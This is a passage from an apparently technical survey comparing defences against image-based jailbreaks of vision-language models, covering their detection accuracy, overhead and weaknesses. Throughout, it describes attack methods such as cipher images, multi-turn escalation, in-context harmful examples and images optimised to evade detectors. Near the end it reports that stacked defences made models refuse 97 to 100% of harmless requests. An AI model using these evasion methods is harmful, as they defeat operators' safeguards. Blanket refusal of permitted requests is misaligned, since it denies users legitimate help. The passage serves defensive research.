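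One more token adds about 0.1% to the computation for the running example's 936 tokens. A separate guard model would have to process the text from the beginning to make the same check.

This figure is a share of the whole response, while the contrastive method's 5.5% is a share of prefill alone. The comparison also leaves out the computation spent generating an answer that the operator then blocks. A detector that flags an attack before decoding saves all 300 output tokens, whereas a check at the end saves none.

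### Harmless requests that look unusual

A detector trained only on harmless examples can easily mistake an unfamiliar request for an attack. The contrastive-scoring researchers showed this with Nian and colleagues' detector, JailDAM, which they trained on general questions from MM-Vet. JailDAM uses an autoencoder on features from a separate image and text encoder. In the first test, on attacks and more MM-Vet questions, its AUROC was 0.913 and its precision was 95%.

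They then added medical images with questions, and ordinary text-only instructions. AUROC fell to 0.706 and precision to 57%, while recall stayed at about 95%. JailDAM's average anomaly score was 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions, so the harmless medical questions scored slightly higher than the attacks.

Learning to Detect also trains its autoencoder only on harmless requests, but the autoencoder's input is probabilities of harm rather than a description of the image. A medical scan could look very different from the training images and still produce low probabilities at every layer. Liang and colleagues tested this idea with questions from MMMU, a set of university-level problems with images. On LLaVA-1.6, the average scores were 0.029 for art, 0.102 for computer science and 0.113 for mathematics, compared with 0.104 for MM-Vet v2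 and 0.48 or more for every type of attack.

Some questions can be false positives even when the average score is below the threshold, so the spread also matters. On CogVLM, mathematics questions had an average score of 0.105 with a standard deviation of 0.062, and the default threshold was 0.207. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 5% of these questions would cross the threshold. This is encouraging for unfamiliar material, but the three academic subjects tested don't include medical images or harmless questions about dangerous topics.

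### Attacks and tests outside the training data

The contrastive method did poorly on multi-turn jailbreaks, in which the attacker begins with innocent messages and gradually makes them more harmful. The detector's accuracy was 11.2% when its training data contained no examples of this attack. Adding five to ten examples improved it greatly, with little harm to its results on other attacks. The operator therefore needs another way to find the first few examples of a new attack, since the detector may not flag them.

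Two research groups tested some of the same older detectors on the same two models, so their results give an idea of how much AUROC depends on the test. HiddenDetect, the only detector in this table not yet described, looks for refusal-related signals in the model's hidden states.

| Detector | Protected model | AUROC in the contrastive-scoring study | AUROC in Liang and colleagues' later version |
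|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | LLaVA-1.6 | 0.754 | 0.635 |
| GradSafe | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.720 | 0.941 |
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA-1.6 | 0.901 | 0.823 |
| HiddenDetect | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.799 | 0.775 |
| JailGuard | LLaVA-1.6 | 0.778 | 0.476 |
| JailGuard | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.440 | 0.477 |

Some of these scores differ by 0.2 or more, so the small gap between the best contrastive result on LLaVA-1.6 (0.986) and Learning to Detect (0.982) can't show which is better. Each group also designed its own detector and test, and found that its detector did best. An independent test of both on the same data would be more informative than either paper.

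The contrastive-scoring paper cites work suggesting that such classifiers may learn trigger words and surface patterns, and fail when the wording changes. Its projection could have this problem because it is trained partly to group examples by dataset. The test includes pairs of similar-looking harmful and harmless prompts, which are harder to tell apart by style alone, but the reported scores combine these pairs with easier examples.

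### The access and data an operator needs

Contrastive scoring, Learning to Detect, GradSafe and the cache-reading token all need white-box access, so they suit a model's developer or anyone who runs an open model. Servers normally discard hidden states once the next layer has used them, so the operator has to change the serving software to save the ones a detector needs.

First-token confidence requires less access, since some services return the probabilities of output tokens. JailDAM requires none, and the contrastive-scoring researchers improved it by training a second autoencoder on harmful examples and scoring each request by the difference between the two autoencoders' reconstruction errors. On their main test, this raised recall from 70.6% to 93.4%, lowered the false positive rate from 27.1% to 24.4% and raised AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915. The improvement weakens their claim that a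 detector must use the protected model's own hidden states, although hidden states did give better results.

Detectors based on hidden states don't transfer directly between models. The same position in the hidden-state vector means different things in two models, and the best layer changes too. After an update to the protected model, the operator should check the detector and probably fit it again. Refitting Learning to Detect takes seconds of computation, and choosing a contrastive layer takes minutes. Collecting suitable examples takes more effort, especially the harmless ones, which need to resemble the service's real traffic because they determine the threshold.

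### Attackers who can imitate the detector

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't cover future attacks designed to manipulate hidden states. Such an attack would naturally extend existing methods. An attacker with the weights of the model and detector could optimise an image for a low detection score as well as a jailbreak, because both detectors' scores change smoothly enough with the hidden states for the same optimisation to work.

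Keeping the detector secret would offer only limited protection. If the model is open, an attacker could train a similar detector on public data in a few minutes and optimise attacks against it. Learning to Detect gave almost the same results with two different sources of harmful requests, which suggests that the attacker's detector might behave much like the original.

With JailGuard, an attack must at least survive random alterations to the input. The hidden-state detectors give the same input the same score every time, so an attacker who finds one image that passes can keep reusing it. But the image must both pass the detector and get a harmful answer from the model, and a hidden state that looks harmless may also be one from which the model answers harmlessly. Experiments are needed to find out how often an attacker can achieve both. The high AUROC figures don't show this, because they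 were all measured on attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector.

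## How do guard models and changes to the model compare?

Detectors that read hidden states determine only whether the model should answer. An operator can instead use a separate guard model for this, correct the model's internal values while it answers, or train the model differently. In most published timings, these defences add 9 to 44% to the time an ordinary answer takes, compared with over 700% for JailGuard when it runs its eight variants one after another. But each defence fails on different attacks, and combining several in one model can make it refuse almost everything.

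### Guard models

A guard model has to read the image itself to recognise an image jailbreak before the protected model answers. This can take more computation than the protected model uses to read the request and answer it. Suppose the guard has 12 billion weights and reads the same 636 tokens of image and question as the 7-billion-weight model in the running example. The guard uses about 1.5 × 10¹³ operations, slightly more than the 1.3 × 10¹³ that the smaller model needs for the request and a 300-token answer.

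The delay is much shorter than the operation count suggests. On the A100 in that example, reading the request takes about 0.05 seconds, and generating a verdict of a few tokens takes about another 0.05 seconds. If the guard wrote 200 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, the user would wait about 2.5 seconds, which is longer than the answer itself takes. The guard's weights also take up 24 GB of memory, about six times as much as the caches for JailGuard's eight variants. But the server loads those weights once and shares them between all users, while every request needs its own caches.

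*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) tested Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta that accepts text and images, with LLaVA-1.5-7B. The guard did very well on attacks confined to one kind of input but struggled with substitution ciphers, which hide the harmful words in a code that the protected model has to work out. A separate guard that doesn't solve the cipher has nothing obviously harmful to flag. One colour-based cipher succeeded more than 90% of the time without a defence.

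### Asking the model to judge its own answer

ECSO (Eyes Closed, Safety On) uses the protected model as its own guard, so it needs no extra weights. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the request normally.
2. A second prompt asks the model whether that answer is harmful.
3. If the model says no, the user gets the answer.
4. If it says yes, the model describes the image in words, concentrating on what the question asks about.
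5. The model answers again from the description and the question, without the image.

The last step relies on the language model's text-based safety training, which Liu and colleagues found much more effective when there is no image.

For a harmless request, ECSO adds only the verdict. If the server has discarded the key-value cache, the model has to reprocess about 1,000 tokens, which roughly doubles the operations but adds only about 0.05 seconds to a 2.2-second answer. A flagged request takes about five seconds in the same example, because the model also writes a 100-token description and a second full answer. Either way, the user sees nothing until the verdict, so the wait for the first word rises from 0.03 seconds to more than two seconds.

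Results vary widely with the attack. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ECSO reduced the success rates of FigStep and VAJM to around 10%, according to *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, but it was ineffective against attacks that work mainly through text, where removing the image can't help much.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* found that ECSO barely affected FigStep on the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, reducing the attack's success rate from 15% to 14%. ECSO also slightly lowered the average score on ordinary image tasks, from 72.1 to 69.7. This is probably because the model wrongly judges some harmless answers harmful and then has to answer from a description of the image, which may leave out the detail the user asked about.

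### A small judge that adds safe examples

The same paper, from September 2026, proposes a defence that combines a small guard with a change to the prompt. The defence targets attacks that fill the prompt with examples of harmful questions and compliant answers. Eight such examples with optimised images raised the attack success rate from 26% to 58% on Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 16% to 44% on GPT-5.4, a commercial model from OpenAI.

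The researchers treat the model as if it had a safe mode and a harmful mode, with each example shifting the odds between them:

log(odds of harmful mode) = log[λ/(1 − λ)] + h × α − b × β.

λ is the probability of the harmful mode before any examples, h and b are the numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and α and β are how much evidence each harmful and each harmless example contributes. For instance, if λ is 10% and α and β are both 0.4, eight harmful examples raise the probability of the harmful mode to 73%, and adding five harmless ones then lowers it to 27%.

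This is a simplification, but it has some predictive value. The researchers fitted a similar equation to some of their measurements and used it to predict attack success in the others, with an average error of about three percentage points.

Adding harmless examples to every request would make ordinary answers worse, so a detector first scores each request between 0 and 1. The detector is a classifier built on CLIP, a small pre-trained encoder of images and text. The defence passes low-scoring requests to the model unchanged, refuses high-scoring ones, and places five harmless examples just before the question in the rest.

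With optimised images, the defence lowered attack success on Qwen3-VL-8B from 57.65% to 25.61%, while the score on ordinary tasks fell only from 72.1 to 71.5. It refused 25.1% of the attacks outright and added examples to 74.6%, about a third of which still succeeded. Refusals alone left attack success at 46.79% and examples alone left it at 34.89%, so both parts helped.

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector alone missed 3.3% of harmful inputs and flagged 2.4% of harmless ones. If one request in 100 were an attack, about 29% of flagged requests would be attacks, compared with 4% for JailGuard. But the detector was trained on harmful questions written by GPT-5 and short factual questions about photographs, and the two are easy to tell apart by style, so its false positive rate on varied traffic could be much higher. Many of those false positives would at least be mild, since a moderately suspicious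 request still gets an answer.

The published answer times for five models closely fit a formula in which the defence adds about 0.09 seconds plus 6.6% of the model's own answer time. The 0.09 seconds probably comes from the detector, which is the same for every model. The 6.6% probably comes from reading the extra examples, which takes longer on a larger model.

This is why the overhead falls from 17.6% on the smallest model to 9.4% on the largest. The fixed 0.09 seconds is 12% of a 0.74-second answer from the smallest model but 3% of a 2.86-second answer from the largest. If the pattern continued, the overhead would approach 6.6% on very slow models. The times are averages over all samples, so the delay could be much shorter for requests that bypass the examples.

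An attacker who knows about the detector can undo much of the benefit. Image attacks optimised both to jailbreak Qwen3-VL-8B and to lower the detector's score succeeded 46.80% of the time at the largest attack strength tested. Hardening the detector against such attacks reduced this only to 40.79%.

### Reweighting the visual tokens

A defence can also act on the image after the model has encoded it. *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Dynamic Token Reweighting* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reduces the weight of the visual tokens that most weaken the model's tendency to refuse. The method needs white-box access but no retraining.

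The operator first calculates a refusal direction d. This is the difference between the model's average hidden states for 32 harmless and 32 harmful text prompts, so moving against d makes a request look more harmful to the model. For each new request, Dynamic Token Reweighting then works as follows:

1. It gives every visual token a weight between 0 and 1, starting at 1.
2. It calculates L = f(w) · d/‖d‖ + λ‖f(w) − f‖, where f is the last token's original hidden state and f(w) is the same state after reweighting.
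3. It adjusts the weights to lower L, usually in four steps.
4. It removes tokens whose weights fall below a threshold, and the model answers using the rest.

The first part of L pushes the request towards refusal, and the second keeps the hidden state close to the original. A jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless, so the reweighting has more to undo than it does in an ordinary request, and the method depends on this difference. When Jiang and colleagues applied the same procedure to 100 jailbreaks and 100 ordinary questions, the jailbreaks moved much further towards refusal.

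Each change must be small, because at the published learning rate the optimiser lowers a weight by only about 0.01 per step, or 0.04 in total. The method therefore seems to work much like an optimised jailbreak image in reverse, with many tiny changes that all push the hidden state in one direction.

Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, as GradSafe does, so four steps are equivalent to at most 12 prefills, or about 0.36 seconds in the A100 example. That is 16% of the full answer time, but the user would wait about 0.4 seconds for the first word instead of 0.03. The backward pass also needs extra memory to store intermediate values.

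Jiang and colleagues timed several defences on ordinary questions from MM-Vet, using an Nvidia H100. The table also shows the success rate of their strongest attack, which combined a generated picture, harmful text in the image and optimised pixels. The attack and MM-Vet results are for a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2, and each MM-Vet score is the average of the six published skill scores.

| Defence | Time per harmless request | Attack success rate | MM-Vet score |
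|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.65 s | 56.9% | 39.7 |
| Dynamic Token Reweighting | 4.01 s | 15.9% | 38.2 |
| CoCA | 4.26 s | 35.7% | 22.7 |
| AdaShield | 5.24 s | 17.6% | 30.7 |
| ShiftDC | 10.66 s | 16.8% | 36.2 |

CoCA compares the model's scores for each next token with and without a safety instruction, then amplifies the difference. This roughly doubles the computation for an answer but takes only 17% longer, probably because the model can process both versions of the prompt together.

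AdaShield adds an instruction to inspect the image for harmful content before answering. This makes the answer 44% slower, even though a fixed instruction takes very little time to read, most likely because the model writes more when it has to describe its inspection. ShiftDC nearly triples the time because it first uses a multimodal model to write a caption.

Reweighting had the lowest attack success rate, although AdaShield and ShiftDC came within two percentage points. Reweighting's main advantages were its speed and its smaller effect on ordinary answers. The mathematics score still fell by almost a fifth, from 29.2 to 23.8, though Jiang and colleagues call the losses on some skills negligible.

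They also tested JailGuard's detection but didn't time it. In their results, attacks with noise images succeeded 10.6% of the time with no defence and 43.5% with JailGuard. Blocking attacks can't make more of them succeed, so they probably counted every undetected attack as a success, including those the model would have refused. JailGuard's numbers are therefore not comparable with the others.

Jiang and colleagues imitated an attacker who knows about the defence by cancelling the weights of selected groups of tokens. They then ran a harder test of 50 attacks, in which the attacker optimised the images against the method itself. Attack success rose from 12% to 18% with the defence and from 32% to 68% without it. This is encouraging, but the test was small, and the rise from 12% to 18% is only three more successful attacks.

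### Subtracting a direction from the hidden state

Dynamic Token Reweighting searches for a new correction for each request. A cheaper approach is to calculate one correction in advance and subtract it from the hidden state at a single layer:

h′ = h − s × u,

where h is the original hidden state, u is a direction of length 1 and s is the size of the correction. Published methods differ mainly in how they choose u.

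Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, compared these choices on five open models, at three layers in each. They took harmful questions that the models refused as text, then added images from 11 kinds of attack. One candidate for u was the average shift that a harmless image causes. Two others were based on CMRM (Liu and colleagues' method) and ShiftDC. A fourth defence was an instruction to ignore the image.

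The audit also subtracted a random direction of the same size as a control, because any large disturbance might raise refusals by stopping the model from working normally. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding a jailbreak image lowered the refusal rate from 100% to 15.9%. Subtracting the image shift raised it to 61.9%, while subtracting a random direction left it at 15.9%. Subtracting the image shift raised refusals clearly more than subtracting a random direction in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer.

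The next table gives averages over those 15 combinations. The last column counts the combinations in which no other defence was better than the one listed on both refusals and ordinary accuracy. Several defences can qualify in the same combination.

| Defence | Rise in refusals (points) | Accuracy lost on ordinary questions (points) | Unbeaten on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the image shift | 21.9 | 0.1 | 7 of 15 |
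| "Ignore the image" instruction | 26.7 | 1.4 | 9 of 15 |
| Direction based on ShiftDC | 25.9 | 0.6 | 7 of 15 |
| Direction based on CMRM | 17.1 | 0.1 | 2 of 15 |
| Random direction | −1.0 | 0.7 | 2 of 15 |

The best defence depended on the model. Subtracting the image shift did well on LLaVA-1.5 and Pixtral-12B, the instruction did best on Qwen2.5-VL, and the ShiftDC direction did best on Qwen2-VL-2B. A direction calculated on either LLaVA-1.5-13B or Pixtral-12B did nothing useful on the other, even though their hidden states have the same length. An operator therefore has to calibrate the defence for each model family, which takes minutes on one graphics processor and needs no attack examples.

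The refusal rates probably exaggerate the benefit, because they count only answers with a refusal phrase at the start. When Yin and colleagues had another language model judge the answers, it also recognised softer refusals and counted 81 to 95% of the undefended answers as refusals. Subtracting the image shift then raised the refusal rate by only 8 points on average, compared with 41 points by phrase search in the same experiment. Much of the gain measured by phrase search therefore seems to come from the model refusing more explicitly.

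The audit describes the overhead but does not time it. The subtraction takes about 4,000 operations for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Adjusting s to each request requires one more forward pass over the question without its image, which would take about 7 milliseconds in the A100 example, or 0.3% of the answer time. The operator can avoid this extra pass by using an average value of s.

This adds much less delay than the original ShiftDC. Yin and colleagues subtracted a direction based on ShiftDC's but left out its captions, which account for most of the original method's delay. Their result for that direction therefore doesn't show how well the original 10.66-second version works. They also assumed that the attacker doesn't know the direction. An attacker who knew it could look for an image that jailbreaks the model without moving the hidden state much along that direction.

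### Building robustness into the model

A developer can avoid most of the overhead per request by changing the model before releasing it, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further) on examples of safe answers. In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested a version of LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned on VLGuard, a set of safe and unsafe requests with images. The success rate of the FigStep attack fell from 15.47% to zero, and that of HIMRD, which splits a harmful request between image and text, fell from about 20% to about 1%.

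The fine-tuned model did slightly worse than the original against MML, an attack that encodes the request across image and text, although the attack succeeded less than 2% of the time on both. These low rates may be weak evidence of safety, because LLaVA-1.5 may have been unable to decode the request. The same attack succeeded about half the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-Plus, which are much more capable.

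Another way is to change how the model represents images. Q-MLLM, a system presented at the security conference NDSS in 2026, limits images to a discrete set of codes. The usual technique for this is vector quantisation, which replaces each visual vector z with the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook:

k = the value of j that minimises ‖z − eⱼ‖,

where eⱼ is the jth entry. The language model then receives eₖ instead of z.

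A small pixel change has no effect unless it changes which entry is nearest to a vector. In a one-dimensional example with entries at 0 and 1, moving a value from 0.30 to 0.42 changes nothing because both round to 0, but moving it from 0.48 to 0.52 changes the code from 0 to 1. The attacker has to find patches close to a boundary or make larger changes. These abrupt jumps in the code also make it harder to optimise an image, although an attacker can use smooth approximations of them.

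Rounding alone does little against a harmful request written openly in an image. Codes that preserve text well enough for the model to read a street sign also preserve that request. A coarser codebook would block more attacks but discard more of the detail needed to answer ordinary questions.

The lookup adds almost no computation to a request. Comparing 576 visual vectors of 1,024 numbers each with 8,192 entries takes about 10¹⁰ operations, less than 0.1% of those needed for a 300-token answer in the running example. The main overhead is in training, because the language model has to learn to use the coded images.

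Suppose a developer trains a 7-billion-weight model on 600,000 examples of 936 tokens each. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model, for a total of 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. JailGuard's eight variants add 1.0 × 10¹⁴ operations per request, so they would match the training total after about 225,000 requests. A service with a million requests a day would reach that point in less than six hours.

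But this comparison leaves out the work of collecting data and testing the retrained model, which may cost more than the computation. The developer also has to repeat the process for each new model. A company that uses a model through an API usually can't retrain the model's image encoder.

### The same attacks on different defences

Most of the defences above were tested on different models and attacks. Jia and colleagues tested 13 defences on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, using the same four attacks. None of the 13 needs access to the model's weights. The table shows the attack success rate for eight of these defences. The CS-DJ attack distracts the model with a collage of smaller images. "Input" and "answer" indicate where each defence acts, although ECSO also checks the model's first answer.

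| Defence | Acts on | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.00% | 9.67% | 56.60% | 12.87% |
| JailGuard | Input | 3.13% | 9.13% | 56.13% | 10.07% |
| CIDER | Input | 3.20% | 9.20% | 55.47% | 10.13% |
| AdaShield | Input | 9.07% | 1.27% | 37.93% | 1.40% |
| ECSO | Input | 13.20% | 8.27% | 27.47% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Input | 21.60% | 9.40% | 55.67% | 1.27% |
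| QGuard | Input | 18.67% | 2.60% | 0.13% | 1.13% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Answer | 18.40% | 8.53% | 19.93% | 7.60% |
| MLLM-Protector | Answer | 14.87% | 4.60% | 0.27% | 3.73% |

JailGuard had the lowest attack success rate on CS-DJ but barely changed the rates for FigStep and MML. CIDER gave nearly the same results without extra answers from GPT-4o. Averaged over the four attacks, the attack success rate was 25.5% without a defence, 19.6% with JailGuard and 5.9% with MLLM-Protector. MLLM-Protector reads one finished answer and, if it finds harm, has a second model rewrite it.

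MML shows why checking the answer can help. The harmful request is encoded when it reaches the input, so Llama Guard 4 misses it. Once GPT-4o has decoded the request and complied, the harmful content is in plain text, and the older Llama Guard 3 can often recognise it. Checking the answer doesn't always work, though, as MML still had a 56.27% success rate against ShieldLM, another model that checks answers.

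QGuard blocked almost all MML attacks without seeing the model's answers. It may have recognised the harm, or it may flag any request with an encoded image. It is unclear which, because the results include no harmless requests. Jia and colleagues' main results also include no timings, so estimates of the overhead have to come from other experiments.

They count an attack as successful only if a judge's scores for harm, relevance to the request and level of detail all pass a minimum. This keeps vague or useless answers from inflating the success rate, but it also means a defence can lower the rate by making the model's answers less detailed. In the same study, CoCA reduced HIMRD's success on LLaVA-1.5 from 20.20% to 0.33%. CoCA's large loss on MM-Vet in Jiang and colleagues' test suggests that poorer answers may account for part of this reduction.

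### Combining defences

Combining defences seems sensible because different defences stop different attacks. In the table above, AdaShield did well against FigStep and HIMRD, and MLLM-Protector did well against MML. If the two don't interfere with each other, an attack that has to get past both should succeed no more often than it does against the more effective one alone.

When a guard model is combined with changes to the model, harmless requests also have to pass both. A June 2026 comparison tested three inference-time defences and their combinations on eight models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families, using 9,000 samples from seven safety benchmarks. No single defence was best for every model and attack. Stacking the defences made all eight models refuse 97 to 100% of harmless requests.

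Independent mistakes can't easily explain such a high rate. If three defences each wrongly refused 10% of harmless requests and their errors were unrelated, together they would refuse about 27%. The defences must either have refused many harmless requests on their own or have strengthened one another's effects. The same automatic classifier scored all the answers, so its errors could also affect the exact percentages.

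*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* separates two effects that help explain this. Some defences cause a "safety shift", which makes the model more likely to refuse any request. Others improve "harmfulness discrimination", the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Both lower the attack success rate, but only the second can do so without making the model refuse more harmless requests. Combining several safety-shift defences makes the model even more likely to refuse any request.

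A combination can work better if it doesn't apply every defence to every request. The September 2026 defence, which chooses its response by the request's score, lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's performance on ordinary tasks by only 0.6 points, and attack success was 25.61%. Adding the examples to every request lowered performance by 1.8 points, and attack success was 38.10%.
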